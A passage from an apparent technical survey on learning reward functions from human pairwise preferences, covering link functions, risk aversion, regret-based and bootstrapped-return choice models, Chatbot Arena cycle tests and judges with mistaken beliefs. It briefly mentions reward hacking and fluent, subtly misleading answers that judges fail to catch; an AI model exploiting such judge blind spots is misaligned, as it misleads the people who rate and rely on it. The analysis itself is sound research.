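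Repetition also gives the wrong answer if the judge dislikes risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The same people presumably rank sequences of payments by the total amount, so their choices between sequences would lead to a reward proportional to money. An agent that maximises this reward would take the gamble, which is worth $1,000,000 on average. Choices between lotteries would reveal the mismatch, but learning a better reward function might not fix it. Skalse and Abate prove that if all sequences are allowed and γ is at least 0.5, no reward function can represent any of the standard forms of risk aversion. Marklund and Van Roy exclude such judges by assuming that some reward function represents their preferences between lotteries.

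One could also show the judge several runs of each action at once. Suppose a noiseless judge compares the total return of ten random runs of the risky action with that of ten safe runs. With a prize of 1.1, the risky runs have the higher total if they include at least five wins, which happens 62% of the time. With a prize of 0.9, they need at least six, which happens 38% of the time. The randomness of the environment then provides the cardinal information that the judge's errors provide in the noisy models. This only works if people add up the outcomes, but a single terrible run might influence them more than its share of the total.

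Some judges may already treat a single clip as a lottery. Someone who watches a sensible gamble fail and still approves of it is judging the odds, even though the clip shows only one outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training and interface design influence which they judge. They collected their human labels in a deterministic task, so those labels can't show whether people tend to judge decisions or outcomes.

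## How much depends on the assumed noise

We need a link function to turn label frequencies into differences in return, but nobody observes a human judge's link function. Most researchers assume it is logistic. The table lists four assumptions, from strong to weak, and what unlimited comparisons of the same trajectories reveal under each. In its example, the judge prefers the win to the safe result with frequency 0.750 and the safe result to the loss with frequency 0.731. The gain is the difference in return between the win and the safe result, and the cost is the difference between the safe result and the loss.

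| Assumption about the noise | What the labels determine | In the example | Chances of winning for which the best action is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known link, known noise scale | Differences in return | Gain 1.1, cost 1.0 | All |
| Known link, unknown noise scale | Differences up to a common positive factor | Gain is 1.1 times the cost | All |
| One unknown, strictly increasing link for all pairs | Order of the differences | Gain is larger than the cost | 50% or more |
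| Separate noise for each pair, but the better trajectory wins more often | Order of the returns | Win above safe, safe above loss | None |

The first two rows repeat earlier results. In the third row, we know only that a larger gap produces a higher frequency. Since 0.750 is higher than 0.731, the gain must be larger than the cost, so the risky action is best at even odds whatever the link. With a 45% chance of winning, it is best only if the gain is more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times the cost. The true ratio is 1.1, so the safe action is best, but another increasing link fits the same labels with a ratio of 2, which would make the risky action best.

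In the last row, even the gamble at even odds is undetermined again. The frequencies 0.750, 0.731 and 0.891 (the last for win over loss) fit a prize of 0.9 if the judge has β = 1.22 for the first pair, 1 for the second and 1.11 for the third. Xing shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) that any returns that agree with the majority choice on every pair fit the data exactly if we set each pair's β to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divided by its difference in return.

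If the agent can repeat the gamble and the judge compares long segments, the order of returns alone determines the ratio of gain to cost, so the weakest assumption in the table gives the same ratio as the strongest.

### Measuring gaps without knowing the link

Under a common link, adding trajectories can make it possible to measure the relative sizes of gaps in return, not only rank them. Suppose the environment also contains trajectories with returns at every step of 0.1 between the loss at −1.0 and the win at 1.1. A Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 prefers each trajectory to the next one down with frequency 0.525. Someone who knows neither the returns nor the link sees 21 equal frequencies and can infer that the gaps are equal. Ten of the gaps lie between the loss and the safe result and eleven between the safe result and the win, so the win is 1.1 times as far above the safe result as the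 loss is below it.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved a general result of this kind in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate his three conditions:

- If people choose b over a with a frequency of at most q, and c over a with a frequency of at least q, then there is an option d that they choose over a with a frequency of exactly q.
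- If they choose a over b at least as often as c over d, then they choose a over c at least as often as b over d.
- The frequency of choosing x over z depends continuously on the frequencies of x over y and y over z.

The second condition, the quadruple condition, follows from rearranging an inequality. If u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). When all three hold, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice frequencies, and it is unique up to a positive factor and an added constant. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes a later version by Dagsvik for choices between lotteries, in which the utility function is also linear.

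The first condition requires a continuous range of options. With finitely many trajectories, the frequencies give only inequalities between gaps, and any returns that satisfy them are possible. In the example with three trajectories, the inequalities show only that the safe result lies less than halfway from the loss to the win. Each additional trajectory between the loss and the win can narrow this range.

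Davidson and Marschak also exclude choices that people always make the same way, which have frequencies of 0 or 1. People always prefer six cents to five, and a large sum to nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps here too, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum, a conclusion they call "intuitively absurd".

### Using the wrong link

Suppose the judge follows Thurstone's model with σ = 0.71, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1. The prize is 2.1, the loss is −1.0, and the risky action wins 31% of the time. Its expected return is 0.31 × 2.1 − 0.69 × 1.0 = −0.04, so the safe action is best. The table shows the result of assuming a logistic link with β = 1 and reading the log odds as differences in return.

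| Pair | True difference | Frequency | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win over safe | 2.1 | 0.982 | 4.01 |
| Safe over loss | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| Win over loss | 3.1 | 0.999 | 6.94 |

With the safe result at 0, the first two rows give 4.01 for the win and −1.67 for the loss. The risky action then appears to have an expected return of 0.31 × 4.01 − 0.69 × 1.67 = 0.09, so the agent gambles. A different β wouldn't help, because it would multiply both numbers by the same factor and leave their ratio at 2.4, when it should be 2.1. As the gap grows, mistakes become rare faster under normal errors than under a logistic link, so the logistic formula exaggerates large gaps more than small ones.

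The mistake does little harm in this case. The risky action is best if the chance of winning is above 32.3%, but the logistic link puts this threshold at 29.4%. An agent chooses wrongly only on gambles between the two thresholds, and loses at most about 0.09 on any of them. With a prize of 3, the true threshold is 25% and the logistic one is 20%, so the range of wrong decisions is wider. The choice of link matters most when a rare, large prize has to make up for frequent small losses, because the inferred size of a large prize depends on how often the judge makes very rare mistakes.

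### Testing the link

The error shows in the third row of the table. The difference between win and loss must equal the sum of the other two differences, but 4.01 + 1.67 = 5.68, while the log odds for win against loss are 6.94. No Bradley-Terry judge could produce these three frequencies at any β. Thurstone's inverse gives 2.1, 1.0 and 3.1, which do add up.

The test needs a lot of data. Given the first two frequencies, Bradley-Terry predicts that the judge will prefer the loss to the win once in 292 comparisons, while the true rate is once in 1,033. Even if we knew the first two frequencies exactly, we would need about 2,300 judgments of the third pair to separate these rates by two standard errors. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs at once doesn't remove the error. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted returns are 4.13 and −1.68, which make the gamble look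 slightly better than before.

A link can also pass this test and still be wrong. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) constructs a judge who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with frequency 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with frequency 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with frequency 0.903. Under the logistic link, the gaps are the log odds, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.23, and the first two sum to the third apart from rounding. The frequencies also fit a piecewise linear link with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and about half that slope afterwards. Under this link, the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first two again sum to the third.

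The agent now chooses between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise. Relative to outcome 2, the gamble is worth −0.02 with the logistic returns and +0.005 with the others. (The printed proof swaps the two probabilities, which would make the certain outcome best in both cases.) So we can't determine the best policy even if we know all the choice and transition probabilities and know that the link is one of these two. A second lemma covers the noiseless judge, whose labels don't determine whether the agent should take a gamble at even odds.

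Wang and colleagues respond by assuming that the link is known and that its slope never falls below some positive number. They can then compare each new trajectory with one fixed trajectory, invert the link and pass the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward, so their guarantee depends on the assumed link being correct.

The assumption of a common link, whatever its shape, can also be tested. If people choose a over b and b over c each at least half the time, then under a common link they must choose a over c at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Davidson and Marschak call this strong stochastic transitivity and prove that it is the only requirement for three options. In the Thurstone example, any frequency of at least 0.982 for win over loss would pass this test. With only three trajectories, the test will miss many judges whose noise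 differs between pairs. Four or more options allow stricter tests, such as the quadruple condition.

### Learning a policy with an unknown link

If the aim is a good policy and not the reward itself, we may not need to choose a link at all. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, develops this idea for language models. With the usual measure of drift, each answer's score is the same log ratio as in direct preference optimization (DPO):

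h(x,y) = ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

For the best policy under a drift penalty of strength λ, the reward is λh plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, so the judge picks the first answer with probability

F(λ[h(x,y₁) − h(x,y₂)]) = Ψ(h(x,y₁) − h(x,y₂)).

DPO assumes that F is logistic. Kallus lets Ψ be any increasing function and learns it together with the policy. Ψ absorbs both the unknown noise scale and λ.

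The reward's scale still has to be determined, because multiplying the reward by a positive factor changes how far a penalised model drifts, even though it doesn't change which answer is best. In the earlier DPO example with rewards of 2 and 1, doubling both rewards raises the probability of the better answer from 0.731 to 0.881. Kallus avoids needing the scale by fixing the amount of drift instead of λ, so all positive multiples of a reward lead to the same policy.

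This works only if there are enough different answers. Suppose two policies fit the same choice probabilities with different links. The score differences of one are then an increasing function m of the score differences of the other. For any three answers, the difference between the first and the third is the sum of the two smaller differences under both policies, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If this holds for every u and every small v in the range of the scores, m can only multiply by a constant, and fixing the amount of drift removes that constant. In the example of Wang and colleagues, m turns 0.85 into 0.2, 1.39 into 0.3 and their sum into 0.5. This m satisfies the equation for the only sum available, but it doesn't multiply by a constant. More outcomes would give more sums to check and could rule it out.

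Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy. The first takes each candidate policy, finds the non-decreasing curve that best explains the labels, and picks the policy whose curve fits best. This can make the loss hard to optimise, so the second estimates the curve by smooth regression. The third treats the task as a ranking problem. In proof-of-concept tests on synthetic data and Qwen3 language models, the methods were robust to a wrong link, as the theory predicts. All three still assume one link for every prompt, so the model is wrong if judges are more careful with short answers than with long ones.

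*Sign-SZPO* (2025) also aims to optimise a policy without a known link, and assumes only that preferences are positively related to rewards. The two-link example applies to any method of this kind that compares single trajectories. If outcomes are random and there are only a few, such a method needs a further assumption to find the best policy.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Most people fit Bradley-Terry without testing it, and the algorithm returns a reward function even when the model is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, the fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry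 model with the smallest average divergence from the judge's choice probabilities on those pairs.

If the judge follows Bradley-Terry, the weights don't matter, because the divergence can be zero on every pair at once. Otherwise the weights can affect which option ranks first. In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0. The judge prefers A to B and A to C with log odds of 0.2, and B to C with log odds of 1.0. The corresponding choice frequencies are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.73, so the majority is right about every pair.

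Fitting Bradley-Terry with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and C's score fixed at 0 gives scores of 0.52 for A and 0.63 for B. The fit ranks B above A, although the judge prefers A in most comparisons of the two. If the judge has the same preferences but compares A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the scores become 0.61 and 0.54, and A ranks first again.

This happens because the log odds don't add up. Those for A over B and B over C sum to 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, but those for A over C are only 0.2, a discrepancy of 1.0. Xing proves that when all frequencies are close to one half, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a weighted least-squares projection, which changes the log odds as little as possible, in weighted squared distance, to make them add up. With equal weights, each pair's log odds change by a third of the discrepancy, so those for A over B fall from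 0.2 to about −0.1. If the A-B pair has three times the weight of each other pair, its log odds fall by only a seventh of the discrepancy and stay positive.

The same paper gives a general test for when comparisons connect all the options and no frequency is 0 or 1. A Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. If it fits, the scores are unique up to a constant. A non-zero sum doesn't show why the model fails to fit, because the wrong link can also produce one, as in the Thurstone example.

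### When the log odds add up for another reason

Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the scores are returns. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. This can easily happen with synthetic data, where a developer may take the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. Suppose the strong model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loses to it with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1. The odds are 5 to 1 for B over C and 15 to 1 for A over C. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the log odds add up exactly.

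The fitted score of each answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. No judge compares the answers, so if the strong model begins its answers with a certain phrase more often than the weak one does, that phrase raises an answer's score whether or not anyone values it.

Human judges can have biases that add up in the same way. Suppose a judge gives a familiar format a fixed bonus in every comparison. The bonus behaves like part of the return, so the cycle sums stay at zero and the reward model learns the true returns plus the bonus. More data of the same kind will only make the estimate of this combined value more precise.

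Xing combines bias and uneven care in one formula:

log odds = bias + β × difference in return,

where each pair can have its own bias and its own β. If the biases are unrestricted, any returns at all fit any labels, because the bias can make up whatever is missing. The judge who prefers the win with log odds of 1.1 might value it at 1 less than the safe result, with β = 1 and a bias of 2.1 towards it. This is weaker than the last row of the table at the start, since not even the order of the returns remains. Neither a larger model nor a prior over rewards solves the problem by adding evidence, because the labels are equally likely under all these explanations. A prior can only favour one of them in advance.

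### Limited attention and cycles in real votes

Xing lets β vary because judges have limited attention. In a standard economic model of limited attention, a judge examines the options only as far as the effort is worthwhile, and β is the inverse of the effort required to get information. A fluent but subtly misleading answer may be worse than one with an obvious contradiction, but fewer judges will notice its flaw. An even split of the votes can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good or that the difference is hard to see. Under Bradley-Terry, it always means that they are about equally good. This is a serious problem for safety work, because the flaws researchers most want to penalise are often the hardest to notice.

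To look for signs of uneven attention, Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, chance alone produced an average of 2.5%, and the probability of a result at least as large as the real one was 0.008. The estimated excess over chance was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer may take more effort.

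The violation is real but small. After a correction for sampling noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of at most one bit, so Bradley-Terry is probably good enough for ranking these 32 models. The result isn't direct evidence about attention. Xing notes that the votes mix many prompts and many people, which can produce cycles by itself, and that the platform chose which models to pair. A normal link instead of a logistic one seems a less likely explanation, because the largest log odds were close to 1.8 and the two curves hardly differ in that range.

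Some judges' preferences don't fit any set of returns, so a model has none to recover. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who compares robots by position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, C, B on position; B, A, C on speed; and C, B, A on stability. This person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. A group can have circular preferences like these even if every member has a consistent ranking.

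For such cases, Colaço Carr and colleagues drop the reward function and look for a policy that, on average, does at least as well as any other in direct comparison. Wang and colleagues use a similar criterion called the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. If the preferences among the three robots are equally strong, the von Neumann winner picks each robot with equal probability.

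The von Neumann winner criterion doesn't require assuming a link function, but it rewards winning often, not winning by a lot. Suppose the risky action returns 10 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, while the safe action returns 0. The risky action's expected return is 2.3, but a Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 prefers its outcome to the safe one only 49% of the time, so the von Neumann winner chooses the safe action. If returns exist and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner and expected return criteria agree. They can disagree in a gamble because only expected return depends on cardinal information.

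### Pairs that people call incomparable

All of these models assume the judge picks one of the two options. Judges sometimes say they can't compare the two, and researchers usually discard such pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this answer as information. One car trip may be faster and the other safer, and someone who cares about both but has no fixed rate for trading speed against safety has good reason not to choose.

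In their model, every trajectory has a separate return for each objective, and the judge chooses among four labels. Let D be the sum of the differences in return over all objectives, and let S measure how much these differences vary between objectives. (S is the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from their average.) The probability of each label is proportional to e raised to its score:

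| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | D/2 |
| Second is better | −D/2 |
| Equally good | a |
| Incomparable | b + cS |

The numbers a, b and c determine how readily the judge answers "equally good" or "incomparable". With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, if the first trip is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, then D = 0 and S = 4.2, and the judge answers "incomparable" 94% of the time. If the trips are equal on both objectives, that answer falls to 17%, and "equally good" is the most common at 48%. A judge with only the first two labels would choose each trip half the time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry fit would treat the two pairs as the same.

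Under this model, the odds of "first is better" to "second is better" are e^D, however large the conflict. We can therefore discard the incomparable pairs, fit Bradley-Terry to the rest, and still get the right difference in total return, but we lose the information about where the objectives conflict. This result doesn't apply to people who are forced to choose, since the model doesn't describe how they would answer.

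Even with all four labels, the separate objectives are only partly identifiable. Drago and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the total return up to the usual constant, and the conflict between objectives up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives produce the same labels, so we can't tell speed, safety and comfort from certain mixtures of them. The policy with the highest total return is the same for all the objectives that fit the labels.

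Fitting the model is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, for two or more objectives, no model that gives the natural answers in clear-cut cases has a convex loss, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The model also assumes that people answer "incomparable" because the objectives conflict. They may instead give that answer because a clip was confusing or the question was vague, and the fitted model would then include a conflict that doesn't exist.

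## What people compare: reward sums, regret or expected futures

The results so far assume that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues use two clips of a car near a brick wall to show what this assumption leaves out. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so someone who adds up rewards prefers the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second, either because the driving is better or because of what they expect to happen next, and each reason has its own choice model.

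### Regret and the bootstrapped return

Let V*(s) be the expected return of the best policy from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the expected return of taking action a there and following the best policy afterwards. Without discounting, the regret of a segment of n steps is

[V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀,a₀)] + … + [V*(sₙ₋₁) − Q*(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁)].

Each term in a segment's regret measures how far an action falls short of the best one, so it is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Knox and colleagues propose that people tend to choose the segment with less regret.

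Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ),

where V(sₙ) is the return that the judge expects after the segment ends. V has no asterisk because this expectation may be wrong.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor with a goal at the right end. Every step has a reward of −1, and the left end is 12 steps from the goal. The table shows the scores of three segments for a judge who knows the corridor.

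| Segment | Distance from goal | Reward sum | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, forward | 7 to 5 | −2 | 0 | −7 |
| Near, backward | 7 to 9 | −2 | 4 | −11 |
| Far, forward | 12 to 10 | −2 | 0 | −12 |

A judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between all three segments. A Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 who goes by either regret or bootstrapped return chooses the near forward segment over the backward one with probability 0.982. These two models disagree about the last two rows. Under regret, the judge chooses the far forward segment with probability 0.982 because it contains no mistakes, while under bootstrapped return, the judge chooses the backward segment with probability 0.731 because it ends closer to the goal.

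In a deterministic environment, Q*(s,a) is the reward of the step plus V* of the next state. The intermediate values then cancel, and the regret becomes

V*(s₀) − [r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + V*(sₙ)].

The bracketed term is the bootstrapped return of a judge with accurate expectations, so the regret and bootstrapped-return models agree about segments with the same start. If both segments also run to the end of the task, as complete answers to the same prompt do, V*(sₙ) is 0 and the reward-sum model agrees too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between the models largely disappear in most language model training, which treats an answer as a single decision. The differences matter for robots, games and other tasks where people compare short clips.

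### Why regret comparisons identify the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that unlimited regret comparisons of all segments of any fixed length identify the set of optimal policies. The judge only has to choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when their regrets are equal. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and noiseless judges all meet these conditions.

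The proof uses the segments that the judge ranks highest. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Zero-regret segments always exist, because an optimal policy produces one from any state. The label frequencies order the segments by regret, so the highest-ranked segments are exactly those that contain only optimal actions.

Top segments contain only optimal actions, and every action that is optimal in a state starts some top segment from that state. The top segments therefore determine which actions are optimal in each state, and with γ below 1, a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only such actions. Any reward function and discount factor that fit the labels must produce the same order, so they have the same top segments and the same optimal policies.

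Comparing segments by regret removes the ambiguities that made reward sums fail. If adding a constant to every reward makes an agent avoid its goal, it also changes which actions are optimal, and so changes the labels. A wrong discount factor that changes the best policy also changes the labels, even when segments are one step long. But the judge must recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less realistic where people have less expertise.

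With noisy labels, we can also work out what regret reveals about the reward itself. Inverting the link function gives the difference in regret between any two one-step segments. The smallest regret is 0, so these differences give the regret of every action, up to a positive factor if the noise scale is unknown. The expected reward of an action is

V*(s) − γE[V*(s′)] − regret(s,a),

where E averages over the next states. Two reward functions with the same regrets can therefore differ in expected reward only through their values V*. If Φ is the first function's V* minus the second's, going from the first to the second adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This is potential shaping, combined with successor redistribution because only the expected reward counts. Rewards of impossible transitions also remain free.

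### Lucky and unlucky outcomes

In the even-odds gamble with a prize of 1.1, the risky action is better than the safe one by 0.05. Regret depends on the action, not its outcome, so the win and the loss both have a regret of 0, and the safe result has a regret of 0.05. With a prize of 0.9, the safe result has a regret of 0 and both risky outcomes have a regret of 0.05.

A noiseless judge therefore ties the win with the loss in both cases, but prefers them to the safe result only if the prize is 1.1. One label comparing either with the safe result is enough to tell whether the prize is 1.1, which even unlimited noiseless comparisons of reward sums can't determine. A noisy judge with β = 1 picks the better action only 51.2% of the time, and distinguishing this from an even choice by two standard errors takes about 6,400 labels.

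The tie also means that the labels don't determine the separate rewards for winning and losing. A win worth 100 and a loss worth −99.9 would fit them equally well. Knox and colleagues describe regret comparisons as preferences over lotteries, but these cover only the lotteries that actions in the environment produce. We therefore can't infer from the labels whether to gamble at other odds, just as we can't from a ranking of policies.

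Someone who judges the outcome can't be using regret in this sense. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the deterministic formula as a separate model, which they call the change in expected return. It is the reward sum plus V* at the end of the segment, minus V* at its start. In the gamble, this model ranks the win above the safe result and the loss below it, for either prize. A noiseless judge who uses it reveals no more about the reward function than one who adds up rewards. The same is true of a noiseless judge who uses the bootstrapped return and expects no reward after the end.

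### How people judged the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested reward sums and regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants first learned the delivery task by driving the vehicle, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments on a ten-by-ten grid. Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension survey and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 provided all 1,812 labels.

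The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could test how well each model predicted people's choices. They fitted only the scale of the reward and measured the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) on held-out choices. Reward sums had a loss of 0.62, which means the model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 54%. Regret had a loss of 0.57, or a probability of 57%, and a coin flip has a loss of 0.69, or 50%. Regret predicted better than reward sums, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

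A second experiment tested whether people's choices depended on where a segment started and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in reward sums, the choices still correlated with the change in V* from start to end. The correlation was at least 0.3 for both of the reward-sum differences that had enough suitable data. This is direct evidence that people don't compare segments by reward sums alone.

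The researchers then learned reward functions from the choices and computed the best policy for each. Both models did well with about 181 labels or more, although the regret model almost always gave slightly higher returns. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. It also did better in simulations on random grid worlds, where each model learned from labels it had generated. So its advantage comes partly from more informative labels, and not only from describing people better.

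Because the task was deterministic, the study can't separate regret from a loss in expected return. Knox and colleagues tested a model that adds V* at the end of the segment and ignores V* at the start, and it never learned better reward functions than regret did. But that model uses correct values, while the bootstrapped return allows for a judge's own, possibly mistaken, expectations. The sample was also selective, since the analysis left out nearly two thirds of the participants and the first round deliberately included many pairs on which regret and reward sums disagree.

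### Changing what people compare

People don't seem to have one fixed way of comparing segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 participants the reward sum of each segment, 43 participants its regret, and 42 participants neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, yet both displays moved choices significantly towards the corresponding model. These displays can't be used in real projects, where the reward function is unknown, so the researchers also trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. Training also moved choices towards the corresponding model. Reward functions learned from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people, but those learned from the group trained on reward sums performed comparatively poorly.

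A further experiment trained people on the delivery task and then asked them to judge a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on reward sums carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, and participants trained on regret reported more trouble focusing. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but only for some models in some settings. Designers can partly choose which model their labels follow, and therefore which ambiguity about the reward function remains, but regret, which has the better theoretical guarantee, is also harder for people to apply.

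Researchers who simulate judges must also choose what the judges compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories, because labels based on the reward sums of short segments don't match human judgments. Nothing follows a full trajectory, so its reward sum includes every reward, but it is harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

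### When the judge is wrong about the environment

Marklund and Van Roy object that regret reveals a person's goals only if the person understands the environment. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a step left from the left end leads straight to the goal. The near backward segment then seems to end 4 steps from the goal instead of 9. To the judge, it has no regret, while the near forward segment has a regret of 1 and the far forward one has 4, so the judge now prefers walking backward.

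Stepping left at the left end seems optimal to the judge, but in the real corridor it only pushes the agent against a wall. An algorithm that uses the real corridor and assumes the judge knows it too will therefore infer that pushing against the wall is valuable. An agent trained on this reward will keep pushing against the wall. Theorem 3.1 still holds for the environment the judge believes in, but the agent acts in a different one. This matters most when people want help because they don't know what works.

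*SP3O* (2026) uses a choice model that lies between reward sums and regret and includes the expected return under the policy that the judge is evaluating. The judge therefore has to understand only what happens under that policy, which is easier than knowing the best policy, and could learn this by watching the segments. However, a judge who misunderstands how the environment responds could still give the algorithm misleading comparisons.

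With the bootstrapped return, the algorithm handles such mistakes by estimating the judge's expectations along with the reward. The wrap-around belief changes the three segments' scores to −7, −6 and −5, reversing their original order. The algorithm can explain the reversal with a high V near the left end and keep the reward at −1 per step. Comparisons between segments that end in the same cell are especially useful because V cancels, leaving only the rewards. A judge with β = 1 prefers a one-step segment to a three-step segment ending in the same cell with probability 0.881, whether or not they believe in the wrap-around.

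### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms.

- Reward representation: some reward function r(s,a) ranks all lotteries over infinite trajectories as the judge does. One lottery is at least as good as another if its expected discounted return is at least as high in the limit as γ approaches 1.
- Alignment: the judge imagines some policy and some transition probabilities for the future. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with the first segment and continues in this imagined way to the lottery that starts with the second.

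The imagined future doesn't have to be realistic, but how often it visits each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts. By the theorem, some pair of functions r and V then represents the judge's choices between segments through bootstrapped returns, and in every such pair, r ranks all lotteries over infinite trajectories correctly.

For the first part, we subtract the long-run average reward of the imagined future from every reward. The remaining rewards after any state have a finite expected sum, which is V. Each lottery's value is the sum of the segment's adjusted rewards plus V at the segment's last state.

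For the second part, suppose that two reward functions fit the same choices. We compare only segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels, and rescale both functions so that their lowest reward is 0 and their highest is 1. If they disagree about some step, say 0.7 against 0.5, we can compare a long segment that repeats this step with an equally long one that takes the highest-reward step 60% of the time and the lowest-reward step otherwise. The first segment ranks higher under the first function and lower under the second, so the two functions can't both fit the judge's choices. The original functions can therefore differ only by a positive factor and a constant, neither of which affects comparisons of infinite trajectories.

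The constant depends on the future that the judge imagines. In tasks that end, it is harmless only if the agent also counts it for every step after the end. Most algorithms fix those later rewards at 0, which can again make ending look too attractive or too unattractive. The condition on long-run frequencies also excludes a judge who thinks that one mistake can trap the agent in a bad state forever.

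Even a judge who just adds up the rewards in a segment and expects no reward afterwards can violate the alignment axiom. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious zero-reward state and assuming the judge imagines that every segment leads there. The theorem then applies to the original states.

Recorded clips can contain less information than the theorem requires because they include no impossible sequences. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state s′, so one-step clips reveal only the sum r(s,a) + V(s′), not whether the judge likes the step or expects something good to follow. Longer clips help because their scores contain several rewards but only one V.

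The table summarises when unlimited data lead to a reward function that ranks policies correctly, according to Marklund and Van Roy. It covers the case where the algorithm has the true transition probabilities.

| What the judge compares | Algorithm assumes reward sums | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sums | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
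| Regret, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped returns | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The second row is favourable because negative regret is the expected reward after potential shaping with V*. The bottom left entry is more worrying, since reward sums are the usual assumption. Suppose two actions have rewards of 0 and 0.5, and either can lead to a state the judge values at 1 or to one valued at −1. If the first action happens to lead to the good state and the second to the bad one, their scores are 1 and −0.5, and a judge with β = 1 prefers the first with probability 0.818. If the data contain enough such pairs, an algorithm that assumes reward sums gives the worse action the higher reward.

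Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated judges who want an agent to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One judge knows the grid and the other believes it wraps around. From short random segments, the algorithm recovered the same reward function for both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons per judge to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 rewards. Learning was slower when the judge's expectations were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both segments ended in the same state. The simulated judges followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not that people judge this way.

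### Judges who see only part of what happened

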